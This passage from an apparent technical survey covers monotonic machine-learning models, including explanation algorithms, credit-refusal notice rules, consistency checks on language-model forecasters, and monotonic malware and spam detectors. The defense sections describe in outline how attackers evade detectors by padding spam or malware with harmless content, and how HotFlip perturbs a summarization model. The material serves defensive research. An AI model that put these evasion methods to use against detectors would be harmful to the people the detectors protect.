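Corner checks can also explain individual decisions. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) looks for a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is a minimal explanation if removing any input from it would break this guarantee.

Their example is a classifier that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10, for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R). The score is

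max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R),

and a score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has a 10 on the quiz, a 10 on the exam, a 5 for homework and no project, which gives a score of 9.5. The algorithm makes two copies of this record and goes through the marks one at a time. It lowers the mark to 0 in one copy and raises it to 10 in the other. If both copies still get the same grade, the mark stays free to vary. If not, the algorithm restores it and adds it to the explanation.

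1. With the quiz at 0, the lower copy scores 6.5 and gets a C, so the quiz is part of the explanation.
2. With the exam at 0, the lower copy scores 3.5 and gets an E, so the exam is too.
3. With the homework at 0, the lower copy scores 9 and still gets an A. The upper copy also gets an A, so homework can vary.
4. With homework still free, setting the project to 0 or 10 leaves both copies with an A, so the project can vary as well.

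The explanation is that tens on the quiz and the exam guarantee an A. Because the classifier is monotonic, if the two copies get the same grade, so does every record whose values lie between theirs. The algorithm runs the classifier twice per input, without needing access to its internals. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) credits Goldsmith and colleagues with a 2005 polynomial-time result for models with yes/no inputs.

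Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their algorithm with Anchor, a popular tool that searches for explanations by sampling. On a bankruptcy dataset, their algorithm ran the classifier 24 times per explanation, while Anchor ran it 1,217 times. Anchor's explanations were about as short, but in 64% of cases they had exceptions, meaning some other record matched the explanation but got a different prediction. On a diabetes dataset, the figure was 19%.

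The algorithm requires the model to be monotonic in every input. If the model is monotonic in only some inputs, an auditor can hold the unconstrained inputs fixed and run the algorithm on the rest, but the explanation then includes every unconstrained input, even irrelevant ones.

A minimal explanation also isn't always the shortest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the example x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), with all three inputs equal to 1. Both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are minimal explanations. The algorithm returns {x₂, x₃} if it tries removing x₁ first, and {x₁} otherwise. Whoever chooses the order therefore influences the explanation.

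Finding all the explanations is much harder than finding one. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision has more than N/2 minimal explanations, where N is the number of inputs, so an efficient method for large N probably doesn't exist. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) proves that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a given input appears in any minimal explanation. With only a few inputs, a computer can list all the minimal explanations, and Marques-Silva and colleagues did so for every case they tried.

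Other kinds of explanation can still be hard to compute, even for very simple monotonic models. The widely used method SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to their influence. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing exact SHAP values can be intractable for logistic regression, even though a logistic regression is increasing in every input once those with negative coefficients are reversed.

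### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have a legal reason to care about explanations. Under the CFPB's Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Reporting only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this rule, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. Monotonicity makes such a notice more useful. If the lender has published that a longer residence never lowers the score, the applicant knows that a longer one would help.

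One method the CFPB accepts for choosing the reasons for a refusal is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose those applicants averaged 60 points for payment history, 50 for debt and 20 for length of residence, and a refused applicant got 25, 45 and 18. The shortfalls are 35, 5 and 2, so payment history is the main reason. This method works for an additive model, which gives each factor its own points. In a network that mixes the factors, improving one factor raises the score by an amount that depends on the others, so the lender needs another way to rank the reasons.

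A minimal explanation isn't necessarily an adequate notice. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a bankruptcy, or who has both missed payments and high debt. For an applicant with all three, the algorithm might return only missed payments and debt. But under the CFPB's interpretation, lenders can't leave out a principal reason, and they must disclose any factor that triggers an automatic refusal. The CFPB lists bankruptcy as an example of such a factor. To be safe, the lender would have to look for other explanations, which becomes hard with many inputs.

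These notice requirements remain in force in late 2026, but regulators have withdrawn much of the guidance around them. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025. One, from 2022, was about decisions based on complex algorithms. The other, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), described the notices as a way for applicants to learn how to improve their credit. Regulation B itself changed on July 21, 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices. The most far-reaching of the three is that the regulation no longer covers disparate impact, where a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate.

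Bank supervisors' guidance is less demanding than the notice rules. The Federal Reserve's nonbinding 2026 guidance mentions interpretability measures only as one practical way to check a model's soundness. The OCC, another bank regulator, issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026) and at the same time rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies also planned to request public comment on banks' use of AI. Some of the industry is interested in monotonicity even without a requirement. Tan cites a credit bureau's 2024 patent on monotonic recurrent networks for credit risk.

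### Inputs that don't mean what their names suggest

An auditor may read a constraint on missed payments as "more missed payments never make an applicant look safer". This can be false if another input overlaps with the constrained one. Suppose a model computes risk as

2 × (payments missed in the last 12 months) − 3 × (payments missed in the last 24 months),

plus other terms, and the developer constrained only the 12-month count. The model satisfies the constraint, because risk rises with the 12-month count when the 24-month count stays fixed. But a payment missed last month adds one to both counts, so it lowers the risk by one point. No real borrower can miss a payment this month without raising both counts, so the guarantee describes a comparison that never occurs.

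Training can produce signs like these when two inputs are strongly correlated, because many pairs of weights then fit the data almost equally well. Here, the developer can fix the problem by constraining both counts. In general, the auditor needs to know which inputs move together and check the direction of their combined effect.

Inputs that a network has learned are harder to interpret. In 2020, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model, in which one network scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray. A second network predicts arthritis severity from those scores alone. If the second network is monotonic, a higher bone-spur score never lowers the predicted severity, which looks like a guarantee a doctor could check.

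Concept scores can contain more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. In one experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a model had to tell even digits from odd ones using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. On images of other digits, both answers are no, so they give no information about whether the digit is even. The model still did well above chance on these images because small differences in the scores contained clues about which digit it was.

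A monotonic second network doesn't prevent leakage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X-rays without bone spurs score 0.08 if they come from a hospital with sicker patients and 0.02 if they come from elsewhere. The second network can satisfy its constraint with a curve that rises steeply between 0.02 and 0.08, and so predict worse arthritis for that hospital's patients. An auditor who sees the curve would attribute the difference to bone spurs.

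Rounding each score to 0 or 1 blocks this route, since both hospitals' images then get a 0. Rounding usually lowers accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something the prediction needs. An auditor can also replace the scores with labels from people. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the second network relied on more than the named concepts. Rewards built from judge models' scores also have learned inputs, so the same question arises for them.

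### Whether people judge the model better

Even an accurate guarantee helps only if people use it well. The most relevant large study is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the result. The model displayed either two inputs or eight.

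People who saw the calculation with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them. In one unusual case, the model's price was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

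The study didn't test monotonicity separately, but its model was linear, so each input always moved the predicted price in one direction, and participants who saw the weights could tell which direction. This didn't help them notice the model's mistake about bathrooms. The model correctly raised the price for an extra bathroom but by the wrong amount, and a monotonicity constraint permits that kind of error.

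Vallon and colleagues, whose prostate cancer models appeared earlier, also ran a randomized experiment in which clinicians compared constrained and unconstrained predictions. Clinicians noticed the difference more for patients on whom the two models disagreed more. The experiment measured which predictions clinicians prefer, not whether they can find errors. There seems to be no published experiment in which two groups of auditors look for planted mistakes in a model and only one group is told that the model is monotonic. Knowing this might narrow the auditors' search, or it might make them trust the model too much.

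### Testing an unconstrained model instead

Auditors can look for violations even in an unconstrained model. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) does this for questions whose right answers nobody knows. It compares a model's answers to related questions, and if the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

In one test of monotonicity, language models forecast quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. GPT-4's forecasts were strongly out of order for 16% of the 50 questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's for 42%. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. For 78 of them, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been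 worse.

Random tests can miss the worst errors. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela, a chess program that plays better than any human, on pairs of equivalent positions, where one was a rotation or mirror image of the other. Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.01% of randomly chosen pairs. An algorithm that searched for inconsistencies raised the share to 0.09%. In a model that judged human rights cases, rewording a random fact rarely changed the verdict. But when the model had found no violation, rewording the fact it relied on most reversed the verdict half the time.

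Passing the tests is also weak evidence against rare errors. If 3,000 independent random tests find no violation, an auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. That rate allows up to about 1,000 violations in a million applications. Applicants who look for violations will also find them more often than random tests do. A hard constraint rules out all violations, but only for comparisons that hold the other inputs fixed.

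Later work has concentrated on measuring and repairing inconsistent forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures an inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 5 points but only a 30% chance of winning by at least 1 point. A bettor who sells a $1 bet on the larger margin for 40 cents and buys one on the smaller margin for 30 cents is guaranteed at least 10 cents. The paper's measure applies the same principle to a more elaborate betting market. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) extends consistency testing to factual statements, for example by checking whether a model accepts both a claim and its negation.

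Training for accuracy can reduce these errors without removing them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small language model on forecasting with reinforcement learning. The guaranteed profit fell by 67% for questions where one event implies another, but only by 15% across all checks, and some results for negated questions got worse. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negated questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrased ones.

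More recent models still make such errors. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They generated related questions for each original one and trained a smaller model to revise all the forecasts together, using the reasoning behind them. This reduced monotonicity violations by 83% and the forecasts' squared error by 9%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of probabilities removed every violation but reduced the error by only 3%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it for the task, made them perfectly consistent but raised the error by 4%. Neither consistency nor monotonicity is therefore enough, on its own, to show that a model is accurate.

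Corrections like these apply only to questions that someone has already linked, while a monotonic architecture covers every comparable pair of inputs. But tests can catch errors that the architecture allows. In the credit model with 12-month and 24-month counts, an auditor who adds a missed payment to a borrower's history and recalculates both counts will see the predicted risk fall. A proof that the model is monotonic in the 12-month count would not reveal this error.

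## Defense against attackers who can only add

Spam filters learn that some words are common in spam and others in ordinary mail. A spammer can exploit this by padding an advertisement with innocent words until they outweigh the suspicious ones. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes an early experiment in which adding a fairly small number of words got about half of the blocked spam past the filter. Malware authors similarly pad malicious programs with harmless content to evade antivirus software.

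An additive adversary is an attacker who can add features or content to an input but can't remove any. This model is realistic because adding unused content to a malicious program doesn't stop it from working, whereas deleting part of the program might. Fleshman and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, in which 9 out of 10 studies used only additions.

Padding works because harmless content lowers the score. Added content can't lower a monotonic detector's score, so padding doesn't help the attacker. This defense depends on attackers wanting a low score. It would backfire if the score were a reward, because added content can raise it.

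### A detector with three features

Suppose a detector checks files for three yes/no features with weights 2, 1.5 and −3, adds a bias of −2, and flags any file that scores zero or more. The first two features are common in malware and the third is common in harmless programs. A malicious file with the first two features scores 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the detector flags it. If the attacker adds the third feature, the score drops to −1.5 and the file passes, although it is as dangerous as before. If the developer sets the third weight to zero, the score stays at 1.5 and the detector still flags the file.

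Suppose a monotonic detector f flags x at threshold τ. If x′ has every feature of x and possibly more, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, so f also flags x′. This guarantee holds no matter how much the attacker adds or knows about the detector.

The same example shows the constraint's drawback. Suppose a legitimate installer has all three features. The original detector gives it −1.5 and lets it through, but the constrained one gives it 1.5 and flags it. Raising the threshold enough to clear the installer would also clear the malware, because the constrained detector gives both the same score. Harmless features still affect where training sets the threshold, but they no longer lower a file's score.

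### Choosing features that attackers can't lower

The guarantee also requires that the attacker's changes never lower a feature's value. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) therefore sorted the features of Windows programs, all yes/no values, by how easily an attacker could change them: hard to change, easy to switch on but not off, easy to switch off but not on, or easy to switch both ways. They dropped the last group, which included the internet addresses a program contacts.

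Incer and colleagues had to reverse or rebuild some features. Anyone can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program, but a malware author can't easily get one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. The original features also included a separate one for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, so switching packers would turn one feature off and another on. They replaced these with one feature for the use of any packer, assuming that attackers who use one have a reason to keep doing so. They kept 8 of the 13 feature categories, with about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

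These judgments about what is hard for attackers can be wrong. In 2019, Microsoft reported that several malware families carried trusted certificates, which attackers had often obtained by impersonating legitimate businesses. This is less of a risk for Incer and colleagues, who counted only signatures from a hand-checked list of well-known signers. But if attackers signed malware in the name of a company on that list, the malware's score would fall and the guarantee would not apply.

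Other kinds of data need less judgment. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to the log of what a program does as it runs. The log only gets longer, so the estimated probability of malware never falls, even when the program adds harmless-looking activity.

Constraining a model on unsuitable features gives no such protection. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tested this with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Some of the features are proportions, which fall when an attacker adds something else. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples per model. An ordinary neural network withstood all the attacks on 82.0% of the samples, and a monotonic one on 71.5%. For boosted trees, the type of model in the prostate cancer study, the figures were 75.0% and 73.5%.

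They then chose 40 features by hand that are hard to lower without a program's source code. With these features, no attack evaded either the monotonic models or the ordinary network, but the ordinary network was much better at telling malware from harmless programs, with an AUC of 89.9% against 69.0%. Careful feature selection may therefore account for much of the practical benefit. However, each attack was limited to 60 seconds, and there is no proof that a longer or more sophisticated attack would fail against the ordinary network.

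### Attacks on constrained detectors

Fleshman and colleagues tested nonnegative weights in two malware detectors and in spam filters, against attackers who knew everything about the detector and could add as much content as they liked. One malware detector was a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the other was a linear model that looks for short byte sequences. The spam filters were linear models based on which words an email contains. The accuracy figures are for data without attacks.

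| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | Evasion, unconstrained | Evasion, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, linear model | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Seven added words were enough to get every spam message past the unconstrained 2006 filter, and four were enough in 2007. The constraint stopped this completely, but the filter performed much worse on the 2006 emails. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.3% to 82.0%, and more of the emails it flagged were legitimate. About 66% of those emails were spam, so flagging everything would have been 66% accurate. The constraint hurt the malware detectors less, mostly by making them miss more malware rather than raise more false alarms.

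According to the proof, the constrained neural network should have had no evasions. The 0.6% came from how it handles short files. The network reads a fixed number of bytes and fills any remaining space with a padding symbol, which it had learned to treat as slightly suspicious, probably because the malware in its training data tended to be smaller. Adding content to a file displaced some of the padding and so removed a suspicious feature. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding symbol to carry no signal. An auditor who checked only the signs of the weights would have missed this.

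They also tried the method on images, which it suits poorly because an attacker can raise or lower the value of every pixel. They constrained only the last layers and replaced the softmax output because softmax would have canceled the constraint. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all four datasets, and a moderately strong attack could no longer make the model confidently give a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Stronger attacks still could, and the constraint gave no protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

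For Android malware, the defense at first seemed to reduce accuracy very little. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) reports that additions let 96.7% of samples evade an ordinary network, but none evade a network with nonnegative weights. Both networks missed 6.29% of unmodified malware. False alarms rose from 0.21% to 0.75% of harmless apps, which would be 5,400 more per million. A soft penalty on negative weights did worse than the hard constraint on every measure.

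### What the guarantee costs

Incer and colleagues compared a monotonic malware detector with an ordinary one on 1.1 million programs, always training on older scans and testing on newer ones. Averaged over five test dates, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware and the ordinary one caught 74.6%, both with about 1% false alarms. The researchers call this 13-point difference "the cost of security". It reflects both monotonicity and the choice of features, because the ordinary detector also used the roughly 100,000 features that the monotonic one could not use. The researchers don't report how an ordinary detector performs without those features, so the two effects can't be separated.

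Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro made the missing comparison in *More Is Never Less* (November 2026). They trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labeled apps, and tested them on apps released between July 2022 and December 2024. The first three detectors in the table use the same 10,000 features with and without the constraint. A detector gets a high F1 score only if it catches most malware and raises few false alarms. The last column gives the evasion rate for the strongest of five additive attacks against the unconstrained version.

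| Detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotonic | Evasion, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% |
| Set-based network (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% |

No attack evaded any of the monotonic versions, but the constraint alone lowered the trees' score by 14 points and the neural network's by 24. The network has the same basic design as Kouzemtchenko's, so Kouzemtchenko's result was probably too optimistic. That earlier network could use all 545,333 features in an older dataset, while this one had 10,000 and was tested on apps released after its first year of training data. Constraining only the network's output layer was the worst option. F1 fell to 17.5%, and the strongest attack still always succeeded because added features could lower the values reaching the output layer.

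Some of a monotonic detector's errors are unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one and some others, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high as the malicious one. This problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every feature, because apps that look alike on a short list of features usually differ on a longer one.

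MalSets takes advantage of this by reading each feature, such as a permission or function name, as text. A language-processing model and a small network turn each feature into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value among the app's features, and the final score is a weighted sum of these maxima with nonnegative weights. Suppose one suspicious feature contributes 3 at some position and two harmless ones contribute −2 each. An ordinary network would add these to get −1, but the maximum is 3. Adding a feature doesn't change the numbers for the other features, so it can never lower a maximum. The small network can therefore have weights of either sign, and only the weights in the final sum must be nonnegative.

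Reading features as text also helps with new apps, since 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year. The monotonic version of MalSets did about as well as the unconstrained boosted trees, but scored almost 10 points lower than its own unconstrained version.

Another way to lose less accuracy is to constrain fewer features. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, constrained 6 of 15 features in a detector of Twitter spam accounts. They based some of the directions on prices in an underground market, where accounts with more followers cost more. They therefore required that more followers never make an account look more suspicious, so that a spammer has to pay for a better score. With the constraints, boosted trees caught 86.7% of spam accounts instead of 87.0%, and false alarms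 rose from 2.3% to 2.7%. The guarantee covers only the six constrained features, so a spammer can still try changing the other nine.

### Running both kinds of detector

Incer and colleagues built a combined detector that flags a program if either the monotonic or the ordinary detector flags it. Each part needs a stricter threshold, because the combination raises a false alarm whenever either part does. In one test with about 1% false alarms, the combined detector caught 73% of the malware. The monotonic part caught 56%, and no addition can hide those programs. The other 17% depended on the ordinary detector, which additions can fool. Over all five dates, the combined detector caught an average of 75%, about the same as the ordinary detector alone, so the extra protection barely reduced detection when nobody was attacking.

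Microsoft has used a similar arrangement since late 2018, when it added monotonic models to the antivirus service now known as Microsoft Defender. It acknowledged that they detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, and it runs both. Microsoft reported in 2019 that one monotonic model blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is good evidence that the approach is useful in practice, although Microsoft didn't publish the number of false alarms.

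The way a company combines its models determines whether the guarantee holds. Under the either-or rule, a program that the monotonic part flags stays flagged. Microsoft instead feeds its models' outputs into another model that makes the final decision. Adding harmless content can lower the ordinary models' scores, which might change that decision unless the monotonic model can block a file on its own.

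Frequent retraining is an alternative to the monotonicity constraint. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who modified every malicious app, while the detectors kept learning from the modified apps that analysts labeled. Without any attack, the unconstrained version of MalSets had an F1 score of 48.1%. When the attacker stopped modifying an app as soon as it evaded detection, the score was 36.7%, close to the monotonic version's 38.4%. It fell to 30.3% when the attacker kept adding content until the app looked clearly harmless and analysts were unlikely to examine it. A company that faces few determined attackers might therefore do better with retraining alone than with the constraint.

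### Every robust detector is monotonic in some features

Gimenez and colleagues also asked whether a detector could resist these attacks without being monotonic. They consider a set of changes an attacker can make, which may include more than additions, and write P ≤ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ with P ≤ P′. If the changes never lower any feature and the classifier is monotonic in the features, the same one-line proof as before shows that the detector is robust.

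In August 2025, Gimenez and colleagues proved the converse, that every robust detector can be written as a monotonic classifier applied to transformed features. The shortest proof uses the detector's verdict as the only transformed feature, with 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0. The feature can therefore only rise, and a classifier that outputs it is monotonic. Gimenez and colleagues instead use the detector's score, and their version requires that permitted changes never lower it, which is slightly more than their definition of robustness guarantees.

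If an accurate robust detector exists, the theorem shows that an equally accurate monotonic one exists on the right features. This implies that monotonicity itself is not the reason robust detectors are less accurate. But the proof assumes a robust detector already exists, so it doesn't help find those features.

Gimenez and colleagues tried to use examples of attacks to learn features that attackers can't lower. When an attacker replaces one function with an equivalent, the first function's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum stays the same. Their system trains a first layer to find combinations like this that known attacks can't lower, and puts a monotonic network on top. On the EMBER features, it withstood all the attacks on 96.0% of samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. Its AUC was also slightly higher. Tree-based models trained directly on attacked samples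 were about as hard to evade and had a higher AUC, up to 97.6%. Neither method guarantees protection against kinds of attack missing from its training examples.

### Ways around the guarantee

Attackers can also remove features. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) considers spammers who disguise suspicious words as well as insert innocent ones. A filter that looks for particular words can miss the disguised ones, so the score can fall. Malware authors have less freedom to remove features because the program has to keep working. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write its victims' files. Gimenez and colleagues add that some removals require the source code, which criminals who rent or buy malware may not have. These are good reasons to think the constraint makes evasion harder, but none of these studies measures how much harder.

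Attackers can easily set some features, such as the length of a Twitter account's profile description, to any value. Monotonicity doesn't help there, because the attacker can move the feature in whichever direction lowers the score. Chen and colleagues instead limit how much such a feature can change the score and require that changing any one of these features can't reverse a confident classification. A detector that satisfied five such properties, including monotonicity, caught 81.6% of spam accounts, while the unconstrained trees caught 87.0% with almost the same rate of false alarms.

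Ratios have the same weakness as the balance trend in credit scoring. One of the six features that Chen and colleagues constrained is the ratio of links to tweets, which a spammer can lower by posting extra tweets without links. Extra tweets can't lower the number of links, but using that number instead would count against people who simply tweet a lot.

The guarantee also protects only against malicious files passing as harmless, and it can make it easier to get a harmless file flagged. In the example with three features, a harmless file with only the third feature scores −5 under the original weights. If someone else adds the first two features, it scores −1.5 and still passes. With the third weight at zero, the same additions raise the score from −2 to 1.5, and the detector flags the file. Malware authors have little reason to do this, but someone who wants a competitor's messages blocked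 might. Herzog and colleagues warn of a related risk during training, where an attacker could add malicious features to harmless samples so that the detector learns the wrong associations.

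## Monotonic layers inside larger networks

A chain of monotonic layers, such as Tan's credit network, is monotonic from end to end, but one unconstrained layer can remove that guarantee. Suppose an unconstrained layer turns the input x into −x and a monotonic layer then doubles the result. The monotonic layer satisfies its constraint, but the whole network outputs −2x, which falls as x rises.

In *MonoNet*, Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) combined unconstrained and monotonic layers. In their main example, unconstrained layers turn 13 protein measurements of a cell into eight learned features. Monotonic layers then use those features to predict which of 20 types the cell belongs to, so increasing a feature can only move each type's score in one fixed direction. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a network can approximate any function that an ordinary network with the same early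 layers can. The constraint therefore guarantees nothing about how the prediction responds to a change in a protein measurement.

Even knowing the fixed direction in which each learned feature moves the output may reveal little about the network's behavior. If the early layers output both a quantity u and its negative, raising u raises one feature and lowers the other. Any two different pairs (u, −u) are therefore incomparable, so the monotonic layers can respond to u in any way.

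An auditor also has to find out what the features mean. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the cells by how strongly they activated each feature, then compared protein levels in the top and bottom fifths. One feature distinguished cells by at least four proteins. The network was 90.2% accurate, about the same as a shallow decision tree (88.9%), which can be interpreted without this extra analysis.

### Choosing an order for text

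Text has no natural order of "more" and "less". Replacing a word with a broader one can make a sentence logically weaker or stronger, depending on the context. "Some dogs barked" implies "some animals barked", but "no animals barked" implies "no dogs barked". In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) try to make language models better at tracking this dependence on context. Because of this dependence, an order on words doesn't give an order on sentences. A developer has to choose some quantity to rank texts by, and the guarantee then covers only that quantity.

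The models in Zhang and Alanwar's *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) take a statement about a proportion, such as 15 of 20 students passing, and choose one of eight labels from "none" to "all". A small network maps the language model's internal state to a number between 0 and 1. Each label has a learned position on the same scale, and the model picks the label nearest to the number, so a higher number never leads to a lower label.

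On 200 pairs of sentences, this method put 3.6% in the wrong order, compared with 9.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. But the language model can still extract the wrong number. When the sentences gave proportions in words such as "vast majority", the method chose the right label 15.8% of the time, barely better than guessing (12.5%). Supplying the true proportion raised its accuracy to 73.3%.

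Zhang and Alanwar also kept a standard classifier alongside the monotonic one. In a separate test, the standard classifier misordered 10.8% of pairs, about as many as a model trained without the monotonic part (10.6%). They tried the design on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Monotonic layers in a transformer

*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) puts the constraint deeper inside the model. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, represents each word fragment as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Attention layers mix information from different parts of the text, and feed-forward layers then transform each hidden state separately. Cooper and colleagues constrain only the feed-forward layers, leaving attention free to handle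 words like "not" that reverse a meaning, much as a monotonic circuit can take negated inputs but can't negate anything itself. They aim to ensure, for example, that adding a safety instruction to a prompt doesn't make the model's internal state less restrictive.

They replace each feed-forward layer with the update

F(h) = h + A†g(Ah).

- h is the hidden state, which has 512 numbers in their model.
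- A is a fixed matrix with one row for each chosen direction of meaning, such as severity. Multiplying h by A gives one score per direction. One way to find a direction is to collect pairs of prompts in which one is stronger than the other, train a linear classifier to tell them apart, and use its weights as a row of A.
- g is a small network with nonnegative weights and non-decreasing activations. It takes the scores and outputs an adjustment to each one.
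- A† is a right inverse of A, meaning that AA† is the identity matrix. It turns the adjustments back into a change in the hidden state.

A hidden state h′ counts as at least as strong as h if Ah ≤ Ah′. To see that the layer preserves this order, multiply the update by A:

AF(h) = Ah + AA†g(Ah) = Ah + g(Ah).

If Ah ≤ Ah′, then g(Ah) ≤ g(Ah′) because g is monotonic. Adding the two inequalities gives AF(h) ≤ AF(h′).

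For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the only score is their sum. A† then adds half of the adjustment to each number. The states (1, 2) and (5, −1) score 3 and 4. If g(3) = 1 and g(4) = 2, the layer turns them into (1.5, 2.5) and (6, 0), which score 4 and 6. The scores keep their order, but the guarantee doesn't cover the second number, which is lower in the higher-scoring state both before and after the update.

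Cooper and colleagues prove this for each feed-forward layer and don't claim it for the whole model. Attention and normalization can each turn a higher score into a lower one before the next feed-forward layer receives it. The model they use, T5, rescales the input to every attention and feed-forward layer, as *Domain Controlled Title Generation with Human Evaluation* (2021) describes. If the rescaling divides a state by the root mean square of its numbers, the state (1, 1) stays the same, while (7, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.2). The state (7, 1) started at least as high as (1, 1) in both numbers, but its second number is now lower. If the model still rescales states before the new layer, two states can lose their order before they reach the layer that the proof covers.

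Cooper and colleagues also don't test whether the finished model's outputs follow the chosen order. An obvious experiment would be to strengthen a safety instruction in steps and check whether the responses ever become less cautious.

### Results on T5-small

Cooper and colleagues used T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The feed-forward layers they replaced held about 40% of those parameters. They fine-tuned the monotonic model and an ordinary copy on about 150,000 summarization examples, then tested both on CNN/DailyMail news articles. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary.

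| Model | Validation loss | ROUGE-L | Attack success | Average rise in loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5-small | – | 26.6 | 69% | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary layers | 2.21 | 25.0 | 63% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, monotonic layers | 2.54 | 24.2 | 19% | 5.2% |

The monotonic model's summaries were slightly worse than the ordinary fine-tuned model's. With only 200 test articles, the ROUGE-L difference could be due to chance, though a second dataset showed a similar gap (12.9 against 13.3). The validation loss is a clearer sign that the constraint made the model worse. The paper lists "lossless distillation" among its contributions, which is hard to reconcile with that gap.

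The attack, HotFlip, uses the gradient of the loss to choose which five word fragments in an article to replace, and which replacements should raise the loss the most. In the results, an attack counts as successful if the loss rises by more than 10%, although the methods section defines success as a drop in ROUGE-L. The abstract reports that attack success fell from about 69% to 19%, but 69% is the figure for the pretrained model. The fine-tuned model, at 63%, is a fairer baseline.

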